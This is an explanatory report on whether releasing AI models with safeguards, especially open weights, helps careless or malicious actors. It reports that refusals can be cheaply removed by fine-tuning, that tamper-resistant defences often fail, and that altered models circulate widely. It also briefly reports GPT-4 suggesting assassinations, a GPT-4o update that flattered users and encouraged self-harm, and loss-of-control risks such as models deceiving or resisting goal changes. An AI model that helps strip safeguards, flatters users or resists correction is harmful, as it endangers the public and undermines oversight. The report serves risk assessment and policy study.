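# Whether releasing AI with built-in safeguards helps careless or malicious people build or use unsafe AI

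## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually take measures, called safeguards, to make a model safe before they let others use it. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, test it for dangerous abilities, and often run it behind software that checks users' requests and the model's answers. Researchers have worried for years that a developer can do this well and still make it easier for others to cause harm. Other people may remove the safeguards, copy the model, repeat the developer's work without the same care, or find a harmful use that the safeguards do not catch.

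How much harm to attribute to a release depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a careful laboratory trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software but refuses to write attacks, and publishes it in March for anyone to download. A small criminal group, which could not have built a similar model for another two years, downloads it and retrains it, and by April has a version that writes attacks on request. The group has its tool 23 months early. But if a rival company publishes an equally capable model without safeguards in May, the group would have had its tool then anyway, and the laboratory's release brought it forward by only a month.

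### Weights, hosted models and safeguards

In practice, a trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the file can run or change the model. The file is easy to copy, but making it is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

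Developers can release a model as hosted or open-weight. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's computers, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone. People often call such models "open source", though most developers don't release the training data or training code. A company can publish a hosted model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

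Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data. It costs far less than the original training, and much of it is harmless, such as adapting a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Developers also use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, by training it on examples in which it declines them. The refusal is then a tendency stored in the weights, so more fine-tuning can weaken it. Tampering is a change to the weights, made by someone other than the developer, that weakens the safeguards.

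Other safeguards are outside the model's weights. A provider can filter both requests and answers, for example to block requests about making a biological weapon. It can also log use and close accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes these safeguards from those built into the model. Built-in safeguards are hard to separate from the model, but anyone who downloads a model can trivially switch off the filters that come with it.

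| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Travel with the model, but fine-tuning can weaken or remove them |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of the training data | In the weights, as a gap | Travels with the model and resists fine-tuning, but users can supply the missing material from elsewhere |
| Filters on requests and answers | In separate software | Stay behind, or come along as an extra that the user can switch off |
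| Logs and account bans | On the provider's computers | Stay behind |
| Later fixes | With the developer | Reach only the users who choose to install them |

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, calls safety training the only mitigation that still applies once a model's weights are released. That is slightly too strong, since the framework also ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences available. The UK AI Security Institute notes that even an optional filter can prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users.

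Safeguards on hosted models are vulnerable too. Users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past them, and many providers sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) emphasizes that banning downloads does not remove the weakness to fine-tuning wherever customers can fine-tune a hosted model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accepts that hosted models share this weakness, but adds that tampering is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. The irreversibility seems more important than the lower cost, because a provider can withdraw a hosted service that people abuse.

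### Four routes from a safe release to an unsafe system or use

Removing safeguards is the route in the invented case. This is easiest for someone who has the weights, including a thief, but access to a fine-tuning service can be enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who used one to remove a hosted model's trained protections. Bengio and colleagues say that stolen weights of a hosted model would carry much the same risks as published ones, though they knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

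Someone needs only access to a model to copy some of its abilities. They can ask it many questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The new model does not inherit the provider's filters and logs, and it inherits refusals only to the extent that the copied answers contain them.

If a developer publishes how it built a system, another group with enough computing power can follow the explanation and leave out the safety steps, without needing the system's weights or access to it. This matters most for a system that is safe by design, meaning that its safety should come from how its developer built and trained it and not only from checks added around it. Explaining the safe design may also help someone who wants the system's abilities without its safety.

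The remaining route is to use the released system as it is. A harmful request may look innocent, or the safeguards may miss it. Someone with no bad intent may also connect the system to machines or data where its mistakes do damage. If a provider hosts the model and keeps the weights secret, the safeguards are harder to remove, but customers may still be able to remove them if the provider allows fine-tuning. People can also still distill the model or use it directly. In each case the provider has a chance to notice and intervene.

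Rivalry between developers adds to the risk from all of these routes. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, observes that competition can make it rational for each developer to spend too little on reducing large-scale risks. Rivals and customers can tell much more easily whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become less risky. A release can also speed up rivals without giving them any technical help. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and turned sharply towards AI products.

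The same authors use the term "dangerous valley" for a range in which a developer's own safety work leaves society worse off. A developer keeps a very unsafe system in the laboratory because releasing it would hurt the developer too. Some safety work can then make the system safe enough for the developer to benefit from releasing it, even though it is still too risky for everyone else, who bear most of the damage if it goes wrong.

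### Careless actors, malicious actors and the bad principal problem

A careless actor intends no harm but builds or runs an AI system without adequate precautions. A malicious actor intends harm and wants a system that will help. The two call for different safeguards. For example, a firm might download a model and fine-tune it on its own customer correspondence. Tse and colleagues cite findings that even harmless, commonly used data can erode a model's refusals, so the firm may end up with a less safe model without noticing. Better tools, warnings and default settings would help such a firm, but they would do little to stop a fraudster who removes the refusals on purpose.

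Careless actors may even benefit from a safeguarded release. A firm that starts from a carefully trained model inherits precautions it would not have taken itself, as long as it does not undo them.

Guest and colleagues call the harder case the bad principal problem. The principal is the person or organisation a system works for, and they define alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. If the principal wants to do harm, better alignment makes matters worse, because the system becomes more useful to the principal and less likely to cause an accident that would put the principal off using it. Guest and colleagues give the example of a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance.

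They illustrate this with an episode from the development of OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to decline harmful requests. When a tester using the earlier version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model did what its user asked and suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, whom it named. Work to prevent accidents aims to build systems that do what people tell them, but such systems give no protection when the instruction itself is dangerous.

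Guest and colleagues note a limit to this problem. Most people who might misuse a chatbot are its users, while its principal is the company that built it. Aligning the chatbot better with the company therefore reduces misuse, because the company does not want it to help a poisoner. But someone with access to the weights can remove this protection by making a copy that serves a new principal. Guest and colleagues estimate that largely removing the safeguards from the language models of 2023 cost hundreds of dollars and could be done on consumer-grade computers.

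Only a few people need the skill to remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. One professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power, however, so for now many people cannot use the newest ones.

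### Two statements of the worry, 2022 and 2023

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can. In the edited version on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky wrote that five other groups will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading group can, because suitable chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving. If the leader held back, it would only delay this, and if it built a weak, safe system, others could still build a stronger one. Even if a laboratory could see inside its model, found it dangerous and refused to run it, a less careful laboratory could still go ahead. Yudkowsky concluded that a cautious leader would have to use its AI for some act large enough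 to stop everyone else from building AI that could destroy the world.

This reasoning hardly depends on release, since the other groups catch up whether or not the leader publishes anything. It supports the claim that one safe system does not make the world safe, but it does not show that releasing that system makes the world more dangerous. For that to be true, the release would have to shorten those two years.

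Yudkowsky did not explain how he arrived at two years, and the measured gap between hosted and downloadable models is now much smaller. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. For hacking and related skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. These figures are only loosely comparable to Yudkowsky's, since scoring well on tests is very different from being able to destroy the world. We also cannot tell from the gap how much the leaders' own releases helped the followers catch up and how much the followers would have managed alone.

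In May 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was more hopeful but reached a similar conclusion in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He thought that people could design useful and safe AI, for instance by limiting its capacity to act on its own goals. But "Even if we knew how to build safe superintelligent AIs", he wrote, it was unclear how to keep others from building dangerous ones. If the recipe for a dangerous system became generally accessible, it would take only one or a few people bent on mass murder to build one. Others might build one by accident. An army preparing for cyberwar or a company competing for market share could find that more autonomy makes its AI stronger, and the AI could then cause great harm while pursuing an ordinary goal.

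Publication matters more here than in Yudkowsky's version, because the argument depends on who can learn how to build the system. Its weak step is the inference from a single malicious builder to catastrophe. By the time an individual can build such a system, governments and companies will probably be running systems at least as strong, some of them for defence. Whether that is enough to prevent catastrophe depends on how quickly defenders can use those systems.

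### The opposing view

Much of the AI industry holds that open release does more good than harm. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Anthropic, which makes the hosted model Claude, did not sign. But in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied ever having sought a ban. The disagreement is over models that do have dangerous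 capabilities.

One argument for open release is that one more model adds almost no risk if criminals can already get the same help from another model or a search engine. This added risk is usually called marginal risk. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it advised building the capacity to monitor them and act. Models have become far more capable since then. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

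Another argument for publishing weights is that defenders and researchers need them. Microsoft concedes that developers can't control weights once they are published, but argues that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need comparable models. A security team can adapt an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, and some research into how models work is impossible without the weights. But Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

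Restricting the release of AI models also risks concentrating power in a few companies or governments, and this risk grows with the value of what they keep to themselves. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power (article summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Bengio shared part of this concern in 2023, arguing that a world government with total surveillance would probably fail even at preventing dangerous AI, because it would be busy keeping itself in power.

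### Four questions for any release

These disagreements are easier to settle when they concern a particular model. Did its release give others a harmful ability ready to use, a set of weights, a description, or only a reason to hurry? It also matters who gained it, because a state laboratory that could have built the model itself gains less than a lone fraudster does. How much skill and money were needed by the person who first removed the safeguards, and how much by the people who downloaded the result?

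The last question is how much sooner careless or malicious people obtained unsafe AI than they would have without the release. It is the hardest to answer because we can't observe what would have happened without the release. The closest measure is lead time, the period between the first model with a given ability and the moment others can obtain the same ability without that model's safeguards. But a short lead time may mean either that the release helped others a great deal or that rivals were about to develop the ability on their own.

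## Open-weight models whose safeguards were removed

The best-known early case began in February 2023, when Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, giving anyone access to them. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

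LLaMA was a base model, meaning it had been trained on a huge amount of writing to continue text but had no further training in how to respond to requests. Meta had not trained it to refuse, so there were no refusals to remove. Its only safeguard was that people had to apply for the weights, and this failed within days, when the weights leaked. The leak is therefore evidence about restricting access to weights, not about safeguards inside a model.

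In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including chat versions trained to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. In October 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had cut the refusal rate of the largest chat version, with 70 billion weights, to about 1%, using a single graphics card and less than $200. In the same month a team led by Xiangyu Qi showed that a hosted model could have the same weakness. They undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by paying OpenAI a few dollars to fine-tune it on ten examples.

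Meta had also released base versions of Llama 2, so people who wanted a model without refusals could already get one. But base models follow instructions badly. Meta's chat training had made Llama 2 a useful assistant, and people who removed the refusals kept the rest of that training. In this respect the chat version, which had safeguards, was a better starting point for misuse than the base version.

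Competition gave Meta a reason to keep publishing weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that Meta must not depend on a competitor's closed models. He added that open release did not undercut Meta's revenue, since selling access to models was not its business.

The models of 2023 were probably too weak to help much with a serious attack, but the ones people alter now are far stronger. In September 2026 Anthropic found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a Palo Alto start-up launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many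 of its usual safeguards on 31 August, the same month Z.ai released the original.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model gets most of its knowledge from its first and longest stage of training, on trillions of words and word fragments. Refusal training comes afterwards and uses far less material. It changes how the model tends to respond to a dangerous request but leaves the knowledge needed to answer it in the weights.

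Someone who removes a model's refusals does not have to teach it anything about weapons or hacking. Stokel-Walker describes a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. This explains how someone can undo the safety work for a few hundred dollars on a model that cost millions to build.

A clumsy attempt to remove safeguards can damage a model's other abilities, and many models that their makers advertise as unrestricted still refuse some requests. In a 2025 survey by B. A. Sokhansanj, such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

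### The study of 21 models

Researchers from the University of Waterloo, the non-profit FAR.AI and other institutions made the broadest comparison so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They applied nine tampering methods to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and method. Two of the nine methods imitated a careless user by fine-tuning the model on harmless data. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

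To measure safety, the team gave each model harmful requests before and after tampering. An automated grader gave every reply a harm score from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. To measure usefulness, the team gave each model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. They looked for the highest harm score that tampering could produce while lowering the model's exam score by no more than a tenth.

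The limit on lost usefulness matters because tampering can make a model much less capable. When the team ignored the limit and looked only for the highest harm score, one Qwen model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may comply with any request, but the instructions it gives are unlikely to be much use to a criminal.

Even with the limit, all 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Mistral's 7-billion-weight chat model scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it had little safeguard to remove. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by much less. Llama 3's 8-billion-weight chat model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering.

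University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* presents these as results about leading models, but its main tests only covered models with up to 8 billion weights, which can run on a good laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. In smaller tests, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93. Together with Anthropic's result for GLM-5.3, these results make it unlikely that size alone protects a model's refusals, though a larger model costs more to run once altered.

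A high harm score also means only that the grader found an answer specific and convincing. Nobody checked whether the instructions would work. The study shows that removing a model's refusals can leave its general ability intact, but it does not show that the altered models would help someone carry out an attack.

The *Financial Times* and the AI safety group Alice ran a less formal test in May 2026, using ready-made tools. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that they got past the safeguards of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 within minutes. The models then responded to requests about making a biological weapon and writing malware to steal credit card data, and wrote stories about child sexual abuse. Both models were more than a year old, so the test adds little about what the strongest models would do, but it shows how far the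 time and skill required to get past safeguards had fallen since 2023.

### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have spent several years trying to make safeguards that keep working after people download a model and try to remove them. Tamper-resistant training aims to make later fine-tuning either fail to bring out harmful behaviour or take so much work that few people will bother. Some methods simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights until the attack stops working. Others try to make the model forget dangerous knowledge, or teach it false information about dangerous procedures.

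None of these defences has held up well. Fine-tuning proceeds in steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and reports that inventors of a defence often say it withstands thousands of steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. One reason is that each method usually trains against a narrow class of attacks, and people who tamper with models can use a different kind.

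The defences that resist tampering longer tend to damage the model. Hossain and colleagues tested a published version of Llama 3 protected by a method called TAR. Its worst harm score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but its exam score had dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. Few developers would release a model with such a large loss, and few customers would choose it over a rival's.

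The same team also applied seven defences to three models it chose itself. Four barely changed the average harm score after malicious tampering on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model or the Qwen model. Two others severely lowered the Llama models' exam scores and still left high harm scores. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

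Results were better against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and training stopped early. After the researchers tuned the settings of one defence, the harm score of a Qwen model fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but with the same defence a Llama model's score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. A data set with a few harmful examples is more like one a careless company might use without checking than one a determined criminal would choose. Tamper-resistant training may therefore become useful against accidents well before it stops anyone who means harm.

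Even much better defences might add little to the price of misuse. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is still unclear whether collecting suitable training data would be a serious obstacle. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removing them sufficiently difficult.

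Developers rarely report how well their own models hold up against this kind of attack. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer ran malicious fine-tuning tests before release and published the results.

### One alteration and many copies

A defence that stopped 99 out of 100 people from removing a model's safeguards would still fail if the hundredth published the result, because others could then download it. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), people published 3,471 original models with deliberately removed safeguards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users repackaged these into 8,164 copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers.

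The people who remove models' safeguards and the people who spread the altered models are mostly different. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that produced altered models and at least 1,011 that repackaged them, and only 24% of the producers did both. Others made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, and at least one of the three used a partly automated system that takes requests from the public.

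Deleting the original upload of a modified model does little to reduce the supply, because copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and on other websites. After 10a Labs had collected its data, one of the three largest repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with all its models, but 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere. Acting against the few big repackagers would probably reduce the supply more than pursuing a thousand producers, though new accounts could take their place.

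Producing an altered model has become easier too. Until late 2025, it generally took a working knowledge of how language models function internally. Then a free tool automated it. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,000 in under five months. Some of the new producers would presumably have started anyway, but given the timing, the tool was probably the main cause.

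Ordinary users need even less skill. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. Of these, 110 mention a link to the messaging service Telegram, where a user only has to type a message to a bot. Not everyone needs a powerful computer, either. One commercial service runs altered models on its own machines, so its customers get a model without refusals and never handle the weights. It charges 20 cents for reading roughly 750,000 words.

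For now, most altered models in circulation are small. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights are the largest group, at 41% of the total, because they suit laptops and home graphics cards. A beginner can easily get an altered model, but it will usually be much less capable than the best models.

Producers of altered models work with whatever is popular and available. The share of newly published altered models and copies that came from Chinese originals rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen family, and has stayed near half since then. Meta's Llama is still the largest source among Western models. If one company stopped publishing weights, producers would probably switch to another's, so the extra harm from any single release is smaller than its share of the altered models suggests. The exception is a release that is clearly stronger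 than everything else available, because producers would have no equivalent to switch to.

### What Hugging Face allows

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. The platform's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is much less clear whether the policy covers a general-purpose model that has only been changed to stop refusing requests, because its maker can say it was not designed for attacks even though it will help with them.

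Hugging Face has been inconsistent about removing altered models, even when their purpose is plain. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later the same creator still had several other altered models on the site, including another GLM-5.3 that, by the creator's tests, refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The site also had an unrestricted version of the newer Kimi K3.1. Another account offered a GLM-5.3 "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

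Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering the resulting models to everyone. Taking down the most openly advertised models would not stop a professional gang, though it could inconvenience the much larger number of people who would download an attack tool but could not make one.

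### A count of models is not a count of harms

Defenders of altered models object that these numbers are very weak evidence of harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply "turns a model into an answering machine". People may want such a model to write violent fiction, to test the security of their own networks, or to answer harmless questions that the original refuses. One person may also download ten models and use none of them.

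Problems with the counts support this objection. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 models without proper safeguards on Hugging Face. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. But the most downloaded model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, was an early Mistral base model that was released without content safeguards. Most of the people who downloaded it probably wanted a free language model to build on.

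| Count | What it covers | Why it overstates or blurs the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 11,598 (Lin and colleagues) | Models without proper safeguards, in a 2025 study | Includes base models that never had safeguards |
| 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies (10a Labs) | Models published from January 2024 to early March 2026 | Counts the same model several times, and relies on an AI classifier that nobody checked against human judgement |
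| More than 6,500 (Stokel-Walker) | Models on the site in July 2026 | Relies on the labels that uploaders chose |

Because each count uses a different definition, the fall from 11,598 to 6,500 does not mean that altered models are becoming rarer.

The applications people build with the models are better evidence. 10a Labs classed 25% of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75% ambiguous. General chatbots were the most common type, at 37%, and only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. The same unchecked classifier may have made mistakes in either direction, and an application on GitHub may have no users.

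Lin and colleagues studied use more directly and found 52 web applications running on models without safeguards. Some appeared to earn significant money, and one reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. On three underground forums, they also found 32 listings about such models, mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were teaching newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for commercial crime chatbots. The listings are few, but they come from people with a declared interest in crime.

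The clearest large-scale harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For text models, stronger evidence of harm would need to come from records of actual attacks.

### Terrorist use, in tests and on record

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, published a first test of 27 models, 23 with open weights and four hosted. It graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorist activity and judged that about a third gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Each request was a single question, with no second attempt after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably have got more help.

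Most of those models still had their safeguards, but how well these worked depended heavily on the reason the user gave. The models complied 17% of the time when the user openly wanted to cause harm, and 42% of the time when the user asked for the same thing but claimed to be a researcher. Closed models were not consistently safer than open ones. The two safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

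The test also included two altered models that anyone could download from public websites, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are a small sample, but the gap between them and the ordinary chatbots is large, which suggests that even inconsistent refusals were blocking many requests. An attacker who gives up when an ordinary chatbot refuses would get few or no refusals from these models.

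Tech Against Terrorism's register of incidents contains more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help with a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths in total. The deadly attacks might have succeeded without AI, and the totals do not show how many of the attackers, if any, used an altered open-weight model. Some may have used a hosted chatbot whose safeguards failed to block the request.

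Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued earlier in 2026 that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They think terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but thinks this preference makes altered models more worrying, since a model that can be downloaded free and run on a private computer fits that description well. A model run this way also leaves no account to close and no provider's log for the police to request. If terrorists are already using altered models, investigators will often find out only after seizing a computer, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that terrorists aren't using them.

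## Comparing a release with what is already public: gpt-oss and DeepSeek's policy

A developer who publishes a model's weights has to expect that someone will remove the refusals and that copies of the altered model will stay online. The risk that matters is therefore the marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people could do with the altered model than with the tools they already have.

Suppose 200 people a year try to break into hospital networks. Without any AI, 1% would succeed. With the models and tools that are already public, 2% would, and with a new open-weight model, 3% would. If everyone switched to the new model, it would play a part in six successful break-ins a year. Four of those would have happened anyway, so the marginal risk of the release is two break-ins a year. Uplift instead compares a person who has AI with the same person without it. The new model's uplift is two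 percentage points, but its release adds only one to the success rate.

Nobody knows these percentages for a real model, and people can disagree about what to compare it with. A hosted model belongs in the comparison if criminals can get it to help them. A model that a rival plans to publish next month could arguably count too. The more a developer counts as already available, the smaller the marginal risk of its own release will look.

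### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

The most influential method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people can adapt to their own tasks. The method has six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and against whom.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models, for example with search engines, ordinary software or hosted models.
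3. List the defences that already limit the harm, such as spam filters, software updates or laws.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the harm, given those tools and defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever it adds.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats and got different answers. They found little evidence of added risk from attackers looking for flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models to find and fix the same flaws. They did find evidence of added risk from fake intimate images of real people, because open image generators had made them much easier to produce and victims had few good defences.

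The answer on software flaws was reasonable in early 2024 but is out of date, because open-weight models can now turn published security fixes into working attacks. An assessment of marginal risk applies to one model at one time, so it needs redoing as models and defences change.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. A common mistake was to show that a model gives dangerous information without checking whether a search engine gives it too. Tech Against Terrorism avoided this mistake in its July 2026 test by counting only help that went beyond an ordinary web search. But a new model can give more help than a web search without giving more than the open-weight models already available.

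### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 and 20 billion weights, after postponing it in July to run more safety tests. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Competition was part of the reason for the release. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open models.

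In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers describe how they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack, as they feared others would, and compared the results with other models. Testing gpt-oss only as released would have revealed little about the worst that could happen, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

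The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. In both areas, OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety rules require strong safeguards before release. If that rating was right, even the most dangerous gpt-oss that OpenAI could make was below High too.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. It concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. According to the model card published with gpt-oss, the rival models came close to matching the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most biology tests without being fine-tuned themselves. Since an attacker could have fine-tuned the rival models too, the comparison probably made the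 marginal risk look larger than it was.

OpenAI says these results together contributed to its decision to publish. The comparison with o3 is evidence of how dangerous gpt-oss was, regardless of what else was public. The comparison with R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, which were already public, is evidence of how much danger it added. A very dangerous model could fail the first test but pass the second, because it adds little danger if an equally dangerous model is already public.

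OpenAI's definition of High in biology also involves a comparison, but the baseline is fixed. Under the rules in force at the time, a model reached High if it gave a novice meaningful help towards a known biological threat beyond the tools available in 2021, so later models did not change the standard. In July 2025, about three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI treated its hosted ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution. It was therefore willing to offer a model it treated as High behind its own filters and account checks, while the weights it released were those of a weaker model.

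The study covered only biology and cyberattack, not other harms such as fraud or propaganda. OpenAI designed the tests, did the training, set the threshold and made the decision, although outside experts reviewed the method. The study concentrated on the fourth of Kapoor and colleagues' steps, the evidence that a model adds to the harm, and gave much less attention to how well defences such as the screening of DNA orders would cope.

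In August 2025, OpenAI measured the worst that a skilled team could get out of gpt-oss, but people can keep improving a model they have downloaded, with better training data and tools. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the hosted model GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when the review appeared.

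In this case the judgement has probably held up. Much stronger open-weight models appeared within a year, so few attackers now have a reason to choose gpt-oss. The test was also demanding, because OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than almost anyone who might misuse the model. An ordinary criminal group would probably have produced a weaker model.

Other developers have rarely followed OpenAI's example. DeepSeek did not appear to have done any safety testing before it released its V3.2 model in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

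### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of the risk policy for its releases. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) calls it China's first such policy tailored to open-weight distribution. DeepSeek still intends to publish weights, for much the same reasons as other supporters of open release, including research and defence.

DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. Zhao (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* that this includes a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, or resisting changes to its goals.

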